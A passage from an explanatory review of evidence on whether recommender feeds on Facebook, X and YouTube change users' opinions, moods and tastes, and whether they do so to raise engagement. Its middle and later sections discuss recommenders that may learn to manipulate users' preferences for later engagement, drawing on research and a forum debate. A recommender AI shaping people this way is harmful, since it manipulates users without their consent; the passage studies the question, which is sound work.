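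This supports the part of the explanation that Epstein and colleagues couldn't test, because someone with access to the system says that the loop existed and worked through predicted replies. It also means that X kept a ranking signal for at least some time after learning that the signal led it to show people things they were angry about.

Bier said the July change had given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts and cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the published code, the bonus described in *A Like Is Worth 0.5* makes the reply weight only four times as large. Bier gave a slightly different reason when he announced the change. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) quotes him as saying that friends had been appearing too rarely in people's replies, which made the reply section feel "like a battleground".

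X has published no measurements of the claimed drop in ragebait. One user's check, reported in *Twitter thoughts for you*, found that posts from followed accounts rose from 27% to 37% of the first 300 items in the feed. That is a noticeable change, but it gives little evidence about anger. X has also built a 70% penalty for strangers' posts that get unusually many reposts or link clicks relative to their likes, though Mick reports that it was switched off in December. X calls this pattern "negativity", but the rule identifies it from counts of reposts, link clicks and likes.

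### How far to trust what people say

All this evidence relies on people's stated wishes, or the preferences of their reflective selves, as the standard. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than words, because people give up nothing by answering a survey and may say what makes them look good. Ruth might tell a researcher that she wants documentaries, then open the app after a long day and be right to prefer football. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that only the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones.

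The time-limit experiment is harder to dismiss on these grounds because its participants acted on their wish to use their phones less and would have paid to keep doing so. Survey answers about individual posts aren't backed by similar action or willingness to pay.

Following stated wishes can also make a feed more one-sided. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by how much the person wanted to see them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The small pool of tweets may have exaggerated the one-sidedness, since half came from the engagement timeline and few may have been civil tweets from opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without making the feed more one-sided.

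People may also enjoy things they would ideally not choose. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but the second kind left them feeling that they had spent their time better and more willing to use the service again. If that willingness led to more visits, a platform judged on long-term retention would have a commercial reason to recommend what people ideally want.

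### Surveys and written requests

Many platforms already use stated preferences to some extent. They ask users how interested they are in particular posts, train models to predict the answers, and add those predictions to the ranking score. According to Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven platforms agreed at the industry workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper that this can improve retention. But survey answers are much rarer than clicks and so harder to predict, which means engagement still dominates the ranking. A company that uses surveys to improve retention also has no commercial reason to give them more weight than retention justifies.

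Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built controls that let users choose how much weight their feed gives to different values, and tested them in experiments with 141 and 250 people. The resulting feeds matched people's values and differed substantially from their engagement-driven ones. The experiments show that people can use such controls, but not that they would be happier with the results after a month.

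In October 2026 Meta announced that Facebook users could describe their interests and give feedback in their own words. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) points out that Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals, and that TikTok says its topic controls don't remove a subject completely. If Ruth asks for fewer posts about the council and then spends four minutes on the next one, the system has to weigh her request against her behaviour. Trattner argues that when a user explicitly pauses a topic, the pause should last for the stated time unless she deliberately ends it. In the two-selves model, this rule would let the reflective self bind the impulsive one, as the time limits did.

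Even a well-designed control doesn't help people who never open the settings. In the 2020 experiment, 89% of people set limits after the researchers guided them through the process. But very few teenagers used Instagram's optional break reminders.

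## Do feeds change users' opinions, moods and tastes in experiments?

To find out whether a feed changes its users, researchers have to assign feeds at random and compare the groups afterwards, because surveys about what people want from a feed take those wants as given. Researchers have run such experiments on Facebook, Instagram, X and an imitation of YouTube, and the results seem at first to conflict.

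### Two early demonstrations

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from some of its users. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes two parallel experiments on 689,003 people in total. One hid friends' posts that contained a positive word, and the other hid posts that contained a negative word. Each time a user loaded their feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Control groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random. Software counted the emotional words in people's own status updates.

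People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by 0.1 percentage points (one word in a thousand), and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations, so if scores followed a bell curve, a random person shown fewer positive posts would have written less positively than a random person in the control group about 50.6% of the time. Kramer and colleagues argue that even tiny effects matter at Facebook's scale, where they would add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

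Words are also an imperfect measure of mood. Someone whose friends seem gloomy may keep her good news to herself without feeling any worse. The effect on how much people wrote was clearer. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words. Facebook ran the test partly to learn whether emotional posts are more engaging, and this result gives it a reason to show cheerful posts regardless of how they affect users' moods.

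Facebook had not asked these people for consent beyond its general terms of use. Inder Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that published the study, wrote in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the company did not have to follow the US rules on research ethics, but that its practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent. The later feed experiments described here used volunteers, which made them much smaller.

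The other early demonstration concerned taste. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a recommender's predicted rating influences the rating a person then gives. An earlier workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, describes the three experiments in detail. In one, 206 people watched the same episode of a sitcom. Some first read that a recommender predicted they would give it 4.5 stars out of 5, and others that it predicted 1.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. People who saw the high prediction gave the episode 3.48 stars on average, those who saw the low one gave it 2.78, and those who saw no prediction gave it 3.22.

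A second experiment, with 197 people, raised or lowered a real recommender's predictions by 1.5 stars. The two groups' ratings differed by about half a star, while accurate predictions made no difference. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each star of distortion in the predictions moved their ratings by about a third of a star.

The predictions probably didn't change anyone's taste. Showing the prediction after the episode had about as much effect as showing it before, so it probably influenced how people chose a rating rather than how much they enjoyed the programme. When the researchers described the recommender as an early prototype, the gap shrank to a quarter of a star, which could have been chance. But a recommender that learns from such ratings is learning partly from its own predictions, and will seem more accurate than it is. A feed that never displays its predictions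 avoids this problem.

### Switching Facebook's algorithm off

During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academics on much larger experiments. One, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), replaced the usual algorithm with a chronological feed for three months, in samples of more than 20,000 consenting users each on Facebook and Instagram.

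Guess and colleagues found that people with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. These people saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. The researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or on affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing party. Two companion experiments reduced how much people saw from politically like-minded sources and from reshares. Neither changed attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, took the results as a sign that platforms can do little to depolarise people by adjusting their feeds.

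The results count against a strong version of Russell's argument, in which the algorithm holds people's attention by making their politics more extreme. Meta's algorithm was clearly holding people's attention, but removing the algorithm for three months did not change their politics.

Critics dispute how far this applies to Meta's ordinary algorithm. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues objected that Meta had changed the algorithm during the study by introducing temporary emergency measures to limit misinformation around the election. If so, the control group used a version with unusually strict limits on misinformation. The experiment would still fairly compare that version with a chronological feed, but it could have missed harm that the algorithm normally does. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) cites the letter as an example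 of a general problem, that platforms can change their algorithms during a study without telling the researchers.

They suggest another reason for the null result. Most of Meta's users had already used the algorithmic feed for years. If the algorithm had a lasting effect early on, switching it off would change nothing.

### Switching X's algorithm on

To test this idea, Gauthier and colleagues needed people who weren't already using an algorithmic feed. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, For You, and a chronological one, Following, so the researchers could run the experiment without X's cooperation. They paid active US users, through the polling company YouGov, to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, and 4,965 people completed the study. About 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time.

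Before the experiment, 1,206 of these people had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The design therefore contains two experiments, one that switches the algorithm on for people who didn't have it and one that switches it off for people who did. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. For political views, a positive number means a more conservative or pro-Kremlin view.

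| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Thinking the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

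All the effects in the middle column except the last are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column are. In raw figures, 25.2% of people who switched to the algorithm thought the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shares with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were 40.9% and 33.4% respectively.

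If switching the algorithm off had undone the effect of switching it on, overall views would have moved by −0.12. The estimate was +0.02, with a margin of error of about ±0.04, so a small sample can't explain why the effect didn't reverse.

An overall shift of 0.12 is modest. It means that about 53% of the time, someone who had switched to the algorithm would hold more conservative views than someone who had not. But the experiment tested the feed X actually ran, and people reported their views in a survey outside the app. Of the experiments on platforms' own algorithms, this one gives the best evidence that a deployed recommender changed what its users thought.

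However, the change doesn't look much like the one Russell predicted, because people didn't become more partisan or more hostile to the other side. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift more easily than political identities, which may take longer than a few weeks to change. The shift seems to have happened mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

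### Whom people follow

A browser extension recorded the first hundred posts that some participants would see under each setting. Compared with the chronological feed, For You was about 20% more likely to show a conservative post and 3% more likely to show a liberal one. It showed 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because people begin to follow some of the accounts the algorithm shows them. Among users who let the researchers see their accounts, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The groups showed no such difference for liberal accounts. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on whom people followed.

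Suppose Ruth has been using the chronological feed and tries the For You feed for a few weeks. It shows her a commentator who attacks the council, and she follows him. When she goes back to the chronological feed, she still sees his posts, because that feed shows her everyone she follows. She would keep seeing them until she unfollowed him, even if she had lost interest in the council.

The algorithm has then made a lasting change to Ruth's environment, though not necessarily to Ruth. X stores her list of followed accounts, which would have the same effect on anyone who borrowed her phone. Her opinions may also have changed, because of those first weeks or because the commentator keeps posting. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since participants were surveyed while they were still on their assigned feeds. A recommender trained on long-term engagement would be rewarded equally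 for a follow that brings Ruth back next month and a new interest that does the same.

The researchers checked this mechanism by reconstructing what people's chronological feeds would contain at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had not. There was no such gap before the experiment.

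The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the change in opinions. Only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed shared their accounts, so the difference between 11.7% and 8.0% amounts to about ten people. Nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the claim that its effects persist relies on comparing people who had chosen the chronological feed with people who had not. Those who had chosen it were older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may also differ in ways they couldn't measure, such as a desire for control. A follow-up could give people the algorithm for seven weeks, take it away, and restore the original list of followed accounts for half of them. If only the other half kept their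 new opinions, the changes to their lists would be responsible.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed users' exposure to only one kind of post, whereas experiments that swap one whole feed for another change many things at once. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their For You feeds as they loaded. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of the eight signs counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of what people normally saw.

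After three days of normal use, the extension altered the feeds for a week. In one experiment it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut people's exposure to them by 91%. In the other it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, about eleven per person per day, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group.

The main outcome was how warmly people felt towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. The day after each experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. According to Piccardi and colleagues, feelings between American partisans have typically taken about three years to cool by that much. The estimates are imprecise enough that the true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large. But feelings moved in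 opposite directions in the two experiments, as expected if hostile posts cause hostility. Most participants said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The effects on mood were larger but short-lived. In brief surveys placed in the feed, people with fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5 points lower out of 100 and their sadness almost 4 points lower, while people with more hostile posts rated both higher by similar amounts. Neither experiment changed how calm or excited people felt. In the survey the next day, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on emotions.

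People did not use X measurably less when the extension hid the hostile posts, and hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts. The group with fewer hostile posts opened X 1.49 times a day and its control group 1.53 times. This gap of nearly 3% could easily be chance, but an experiment of this size can't rule out a small fall in use. Platforms like Kuaishou track far smaller changes, so a company could have a commercial reason to keep hostile posts even if no outside study has enough participants to detect the effect on use.

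### Twenty-three minutes of slanted videos

The usual worry about YouTube is that its recommendations lead people from ordinary videos to extreme ones. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested whether such recommendations change opinions. They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real videos on gun control or the minimum wage, and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total.

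In three of the experiments, people watched a first video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. For some people, two recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched and two took the other. For the rest, three took the same side and one took the other. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

The slanted recommendations affected what people watched but had little effect on their views. Most estimated effects on policy views were indistinguishable from zero, in experiments that could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both exceptions came from one minimum-wage experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. In a fourth experiment, people watched a fixed series of videos instead of choosing their own, and it made no difference to their views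 whether the videos became more extreme or stayed at the same level.

We can't conclude much from this about the effects of years of YouTube use. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on a small, susceptible group, and their recommendations did not adapt to each viewer's history. The two systems also differed less in practice than the design suggests. The slanted system raised the share of chosen videos on the viewer's own side by only 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives, which is less than half a video per person, since each viewer made at most four choices.

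The experiments are better evidence against the stronger claim that a single "rabbit hole" session radicalises ordinary viewers. They could detect persuasion, since moderates who began with a conservative video and then got slanted recommendations ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. Slanted recommendations had mixed effects on engagement, lengthening the average session by 7.3 minutes for one group of moderates and shortening it by 4.9 minutes for another.

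### Why the results differ

Duration explains less of the disagreement between experiments than one might expect. The three-month experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no change in attitudes, but reordering posts on X for a week did change them. The short experiments still differed greatly in hours of use. Participants in the X experiment had their feeds open for about 44 minutes a day on average, or about five hours over the week, compared with 23 minutes on the imitation of YouTube.

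The kind of change made to the feed seems to matter more. Piccardi and colleagues directly targeted the dislike they measured, by removing nine in ten of the posts most likely to make people dislike their opponents. A chronological feed is a less targeted treatment. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil content but increased untrustworthy content, and such effects could partly cancel out. On X, the algorithm showed people more posts from activists and more entertainment, which may be why it changed their opinions on the news without making them more hostile.

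The platforms also differ, since X is unusually political and Facebook feeds depend more on friends and family. The X result comes from a single summer, under one owner and one version of the algorithm. On a platform that promoted both political sides equally, opinions might move in both directions without changing the average.

The average effects in these studies can hide large differences between people. An average rise of two degrees in warmth could mean that everyone became two degrees warmer, or that one person in ten became twenty degrees warmer and nobody else changed. Researchers can compare the effects on men and women, or on Democrats and Republicans, but they can't see how any one person would have felt with a different feed. If a feed does serious harm to one user in a thousand, an experiment with 1,256 people will almost certainly miss it.

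An experiment on individuals can also miss effects on a whole population. Suppose researchers give Ruth a chronological feed and leave everyone else's alone. She still sees her friends' posts, and they keep posting what they have learned gets a response under the algorithm. Similarly, the European parties that turned to more negative posts after Facebook's 2018 change would still have reached a voter with a chronological feed. Because the algorithm influences what both groups in an experiment see, comparing them can't measure that influence. Liu and colleagues raise a related point about YouTube, where video makers' incentives may matter as much as any recommendation.

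Gauthier and colleagues note that experiments in which people left Facebook altogether did find political effects, including less polarisation in 2018. This fits their explanation, because leaving removes the followed accounts along with the algorithm. But leaving also removes everything else on Facebook, so these experiments provide little evidence about the effects of ranking.

The evidence is weakest for taste. People on X followed different accounts, and people in the sitcom experiment gave different ratings, but neither result shows that anyone came to enjoy something new. None of these experiments ran a good test of that, such as giving people a feed full of football for three months, returning them to a normal one, and seeing what they chose to watch months later.

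### Who or what chose the posts

In several of these experiments, researchers chose how to alter the feeds. Facebook's staff hid posts that contained certain words, Piccardi and colleagues wrote the rule that moved hostile posts, and Liu and colleagues set the slant of their recommendations. Such experiments can show how a kind of content affects people, but not whether any recommender has learned to use that effect.

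The experiments that compared a company's own algorithm with a chronological feed come closer, but they don't show why the algorithm selected particular posts. X's algorithm may have promoted conservative activists in 2023 because it predicted that their posts would get an immediate response. Posts in the algorithmic For You feed had, on average, nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. The company may also have kept settings that favoured activists because people who follow them come back more often. Or the tilt may have reflected the preferences of X's owner, Elon Musk, though an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content years before he bought the company. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because under each one, people who switched to the algorithm would see the same posts and could change their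 minds in the same way.

Engagement rose along with conservative opinions, but this doesn't show that the change in opinions raised engagement. The For You feed also contained about a fifth more posts from entertainment accounts, and people may have stayed for those.

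## Do the changes happen because they raise engagement?

In the X experiment, engagement and conservative opinions rose together. Results like this one have four main explanations, and their predictions can help to tell them apart.

### Four explanations

In Russell's explanation, the recommender plans. Its reward counts what users do later, and training has found recommendations that increase this reward by changing users. Kuaishou has used a reward of this kind, and training produced this strategy in the simulation with tastes on a circle. A recommender that plans should accept somewhat less viewing from Ruth now to move her into a state in which she watches more later. It should do this mainly with people it can change, and it should stop if engineers retrain it with a reward that doesn't count later engagement.

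Alternatively, the ranker may be myopic while the company keeps choosing, through A/B tests, versions that change people. The bias would then be in the ranking weights and settings, so it would survive retraining, and it would favour changes that show up before a test ends. However, Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms can try only a small part of the possible range of weights, and find it hard to estimate which ones maximise long-term retention because that takes many large, long experiments.

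A third possibility is that the system is greedy. It serves whatever will get the best immediate response, and any change in its users is a by-product. This explanation requires neither foresight nor a lucky series of tests. If it is correct, the app always shows the clip with the best predicted response, and it would show the same clips to someone whose opinions could not change.

Finally, users and creators may drive the pattern. People who already want extreme videos look for them, and creators make what finds an audience. If so, heavy viewers of extreme videos should reach them through subscriptions, searches and links from other sites, and should watch at least as much extreme material when they ignore the recommendations as when they follow them. The contents of a feed could also change without any change to the ranker.

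All four could be true of one app, but companies have published enough to narrow the options for some systems. X's published score covers only immediate reactions, so if the live system matches the code, X's ranker isn't planning. Planning remains possible for Kuaishou's retention system.

### The 2021 exchange

In April 2021 Freitas-Groff posted *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the replies cover most of the dispute. He accepted that a sophisticated enough system would change its users, but doubted that existing ones did. He argued that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would be much smaller than both the noise and the gain from showing people what they already like.

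How much the noise matters depends on the amount of data. By the earlier estimate, a large platform could detect quite small effects if it looked for them, though this would be much harder for a recommender in training. Freitas-Groff's point about current tastes is stronger, but it assumes that serving people's tastes conflicts with changing them, and often the two barely conflict. A ranker chooses among hundreds of candidates, many with almost the same chance of a click. If Ruth has a 20.1% chance of clicking on a bread video and a 20% chance of clicking on the council clip, the clip produces more clicks overall if it adds more than 0.001 clicks later. Small effects on users could decide close choices like this even if they never outweighed a clear preference.

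A commenter called reallyeli asked why anyone would favour Russell's explanation over the greedy one. Freitas-Groff replied that he couldn't work out why Russell did. Another commenter, SamClarke, thought that whether the radicalisation was "intentional" was irrelevant. Training keeps the model that does best on its objective, so if changing users helps a model do well, training may keep one that changes them, whether or not it has goals.

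SamClarke is right that selection doesn't need intention, but it needs a reward or a company test that is affected by changes in users. A model trained to predict clicks from a fixed log can't improve its score by changing users, because the clicks have already happened.

In reply, reallyeli restated the question without the word "intention", asking whether the best explanation of why training selected this model involves its effect on users' preferences. One test is to imagine that extreme political content did not make people more predictable, and ask whether training would still select a model that served it. The commenter guessed that it would, since such content gets clicks anyway. Freitas-Groff similarly argued that it takes many videos to change someone, and he expected the clicks on those videos to contribute far more to the reward than any later change in behaviour. He wrote that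 he would find it "quite scary" if he was wrong, because people would be much more vulnerable to current algorithms than he had thought.

Both arguments are plausible for content that is already popular, because a recommender that maximises immediate clicks and one that plans ahead would both recommend it. Neither argument applies to content that reduces clicks at first and increases them only later.

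### What "intention" would mean

People in the forum argument kept returning to intent, which is hard to define for software. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues distinguish intent from incentives, covertness and harm. They say that a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to separate systems that reliably influence people from those that do so by accident, such as while trying out recommendations at random.

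One definition they discuss, by Henry Ashton, has four conditions: the system had alternatives, it can observe whether the result occurs, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and it benefits from the result. Ruth's app could have shown her a clip about bread, it records how long she watches, and it gains when she watches more. Foresight is harder to establish, because many reinforcement learning systems learn only one number for each choice, the total reward that tends to follow it. The number for the council clip may be high because people who saw it got angry and watched more, but the system doesn't separately predict that Ruth will get angry. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent in such a system.

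The claim that changes happen because they raise engagement doesn't depend on settling this. It requires an incentive and a training or testing process that responded to it. The influence doesn't have to be covert, though much of a feed's influence probably is, since few people understand how their feed works. If Ruth knew about the influence, Carroll and colleagues would call her persuaded if she agreed to it and coerced if she did not.

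An incentive to change users need not involve harm either. Carroll and colleagues mention a system that chooses the order of maths exercises, which has an incentive to change what students believe and would be useless without one. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, would judge a change by what people want to want. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, so he would presumably welcome a recommender that made him like them. They suggest asking users for consent before showing them something likely to change their preferences, but concede that a recommender might get round this by changing what people want to want.

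Whether a system was selected to cause a change or produced it as a by-product doesn't determine whether the change is welcome, so researchers have to investigate the cause and the harm separately.

### Who leads whom on YouTube?

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) tested whether feeds push people towards extreme videos, as much of the forum argument assumed. It used real viewing histories from a panel of almost 88,000 Americans. For each of 125 histories, most of them heavy in far-right news, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The others followed simple rules, such as always taking YouTube's top suggestion or picking at random from the homepage.

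On average, the accounts that followed recommendations ended up watching videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched. The gap was largest for the people who watched the most far-right material, which is what the demand explanation predicts.

In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right viewing history began to copy a person who watched moderate videos. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90 videos. A greedy system that follows recent behaviour would produce this pattern. If YouTube had learned that far-right viewers were especially profitable, it would have had a reason to try to win them back, but the sidebar showed no sign that it was trying.

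One weakness of the method is that an account following a rule has no preferences. Suppose YouTube offers Ruth thirty videos and two of them attack the council. An account that picks at random will usually miss those two, while Ruth may choose one every time. Both Ruth and the recommender contributed to that choice, but the comparison attributes it to her alone. The study also takes each person's preferences as given, so it can't show how they acquired them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues add that their accounts compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and that the results apply only to YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less borderline content.

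*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) observed real people instead. In the second half of 2020, 1,181 Americans used a browser extension that recorded what they watched on YouTube and what it recommended beside each video. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels, such as those of white supremacists. About 85% of views of extremist videos came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel. Around half of the views came from links on other websites, but this is weaker evidence that viewers sought out extremist videos than it seems, because the figure for ordinary videos was 41%.

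The researchers also counted "rabbit hole" events, in which someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel than the one they were watching and wasn't subscribed to any channel of that type. These events made up 0.01% of video visits and involved 3% of participants. If the sample was representative, that would be more than seven million American adults, though a single visit may have had no further effect.

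Subscriptions are also a doubtful measure of independent demand. On X, the algorithm led some people to follow accounts that they then kept seeing. Someone who subscribed to an extremist YouTube channel in 2020 may have found it through a recommendation in 2017. The study would then treat the subscription as independent demand, although the recommender had helped to create it. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube may have affected susceptible people before their study began.

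A larger audit gives more cause for concern. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 automated browsers, each on videos of one political leaning. Each browser then followed YouTube's next suggestion up to twenty times. The share of recommendations from channels listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. About 36% of the browsers received at least one such recommendation, although none had watched these channels in training.

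The videos themselves barely became more extreme. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average for the browsers furthest to the right rose from 0.77 to 0.79. An earlier version of the paper, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), had reported that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content", but the published version found no meaningful increase in extremity.

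The audit conflicts with the study of real histories less than it seems to, because the two use different comparisons. Haroon and colleagues also found that recommendations were milder than the videos a browser had watched. When the videos watched differed by one point on the scale, the first recommendation on the homepage differed by 0.58. YouTube seems to have partly matched its recommendations to viewers' leanings. A far-right viewer would get a feed milder than his own choices but well to the right of that of a viewer without those leanings.

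Demand doesn't easily explain why 32% of the centrist browsers in Haroon and colleagues' study came across a problematic channel, since those browsers had shown no interest in one. The system may have learned that people who watch ordinary political videos sometimes go on to watch these channels, a pattern that a greedy recommender would exploit. Nothing in these studies suggests that YouTube was making people more extreme in order to keep them watching. But the studies measured only politics, and a recommender that planned ahead might change something else, such as how often people open the app.

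### Creators respond to the ranking too

Experiments on individual users can't measure how ranking affects creators. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking rewards some messages, so people who post learn what will spread, and this gradually changes what is available to everyone. On this view, a feed can do a lot of damage even if it has little measurable effect on individual beliefs over a few months. Clementson's article is a commentary and doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

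Cunningham and colleagues give an example of the process. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. Their main tactic was to copy posts that had already got a lot of engagement. They didn't need to understand the algorithm or the audience, because they could see from the engagement figures which posts to copy.

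Creators can also plan, even when the recommender doesn't. Suppose a man who makes videos about the council notices that viewers who watch five of his rants come back every day. He has the same incentive to make people angrier as a long-horizon recommender, and he understands anger. A greedy ranker will promote him as long as each rant gets a good response. Ruth's change would then have happened because it raised engagement, but neither the ranker nor the company would have selected for it.

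A platform could measure the creators' share of the effect by running last year's ranker on this year's posts and this year's ranker on last year's posts. If the feed got angrier mainly when the posts changed, creators caused most of the shift, though they may have been responding to years of ranking.

### When companies measured the change and acted on it

Google has described measuring lasting changes in users and redesigning a product because of them. People who see a lot of poor advertisements learn to ignore advertisements, which is called ad blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured this on its search page.

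Google showed one group of users a different version of the advertisements from everyone else for about three months, and then showed both groups the same version. Suppose that in this final period, users who had previously seen more advertisements click on 1.9% of those they are shown, and the other users click on 2%. Because both groups now see the same version, the gap must come from a change in the users during the three months. To measure this change as it happened, Google also gave the new version to newly chosen users each day and compared them with people who had been using it all along. In ten experiments of this kind, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level and then settled.

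*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the main cause was the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked on. Google built a model that predicted the lasting effect from short-term measurements, and used it to judge new versions of the system. Over two years, the company cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half, and reported that this was good for business.

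This fits the fourth claim, that a system changes users because the change raises engagement. Google selected versions of a system partly because they would change people in ways that made them click more. But the engineers, not the algorithm, discovered the effect, and most users would probably be pleased to see fewer and better advertisements.

The case also shows that the noise Freitas-Groff worries about doesn't always hide lasting effects, since these were large enough to justify redesigning a major product. But Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to isolate the effects by statistically modelling the results of an ordinary long test. Each three-month study gave them a single data point for their model. Isolating the effects would be much harder for a recommender that learns from everyday logs.

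Similar results exist for feeds. Facebook removed some quality signals, including its penalties for clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month these people saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube lost 0.5% of watch time in the three weeks after it demoted "trashy" videos, but within three months watch time had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. If either company had relied on a typical launch test of one or two weeks, it would have picked the version that was worse for long-term engagement.

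In these cases, a longer horizon led to restraint. They aren't a representative sample, since companies have a strong reason to publicise tests in which treating users well turned out to be profitable. A change that made people more dependent on an app would also look like a long-term success in the same metrics. And advertising may be a poor guide to feeds. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) hid 82% of the advertisements that some Facebook users would have seen, and time on the platform rose by only 6%. When users tolerate advertisements this well, a company has little reason to show fewer of them.

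Notifications are a more ambiguous case. A system that predicts who will tap on a notification sends many to people who would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) describes an Instagram model that instead estimates how much difference a notification makes. With this model, Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications, and engagement did not decline. *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (Meta, 2025) reports that penalties for repetitive notifications reduced the daily number again, and that people tapped on a larger share of the notifications they received.

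Instagram's 2022 system reduced notifications by finding the people whose behaviour a notification would change most. It was selecting messages for their effect on what people do, which is closer to Russell's worry than predicting taps is. But the system targeted an immediate effect, and Meta doesn't report any lasting change in users.

### Have users become more predictable?

If Russell's original argument is right, people should become easier to predict after using a recommender. Freitas-Groff proposed a direct test of this in the 2021 exchange. One group would use a recommender and another would not, then both would enter the same environment and researchers would check whose behaviour was easier to predict. He suspected the test would find no difference, and thought that result would be interesting only if the test used a real platform's algorithm and a comparable amount of data.

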